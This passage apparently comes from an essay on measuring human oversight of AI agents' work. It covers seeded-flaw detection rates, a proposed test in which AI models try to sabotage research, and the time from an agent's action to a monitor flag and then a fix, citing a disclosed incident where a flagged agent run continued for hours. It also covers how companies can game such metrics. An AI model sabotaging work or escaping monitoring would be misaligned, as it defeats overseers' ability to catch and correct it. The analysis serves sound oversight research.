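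A detection rate meets all three requirements if an outsider places the flaws at random across all the work, weighted by size. But the company could choose flaws that its reviewers already know, warn them about the test, or repeat it until the result looks good. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test, in which an AI system tries to sabotage research, and expect that companies with strong results might publish selectively. An outsider should therefore choose the flaws and agree in advance to report every test.

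Preparing such a test also takes work. The version Chan and colleagues propose needs a sealed copy of the company's systems, and AI models trained or instructed to attempt sabotage.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long it takes to deal with a problem, including the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, monitoring flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A report that people reviewed 100% of flags would not have shown that last delay, which was the longest.

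Response times are useful when flags pile up. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. But a company can shorten its average response time by dismissing flags quickly, raising the threshold for a flag, or letting AI systems close them. Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to report AI-resolved flags separately, which would reveal only the third practice.

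### Why simple coverage is still worth keeping

The table compares how each measure responds when a team changes only the counting.

| Measure | Splitting | Batch sign-off | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by items | Can rise | Rises | Rises |
| Coverage by lines | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Coverage by lines, with evidence for each item and a fixed population | No change | No change | No change |
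| Pass rate in comprehension audits | No change if auditors define the contributions | No change | Can rise if the company hides work |
| Share of outputs with defects | Can fall | No change | Can fall |
| Detection rate across all work | No change | No change | No change |

Detection rates seem to be the best measure here, but they are hard to interpret without coverage figures. The example team's 29% came from catching 60% of the flaws in about half the code. A team that caught 30% of the flaws in 97.5% of its code would have the same rate. The example team needs more reviewing time, while the other team needs to find out why its reviewers miss so much.

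Comprehension audits include only a few dozen contributions, while coverage can include every change. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors use review records to decide where to look, but warn that stable figures don't prove good understanding. Retrospectives need the same records to compare defects in reviewed and unreviewed work. Results from retrospectives may take months, but a company can calculate coverage every week from data it already has.

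Low coverage is also more informative than high coverage, because a company has many ways to report 95% without much reading but little reason to report 10% if people reviewed more. A figure that covers billions of lines of agent activity will be close to zero everywhere and reveal little. Coverage is more useful for a narrower category where people are supposed to read everything, such as changes to permission checks or monitoring code, because even one unread change there is worth asking about.
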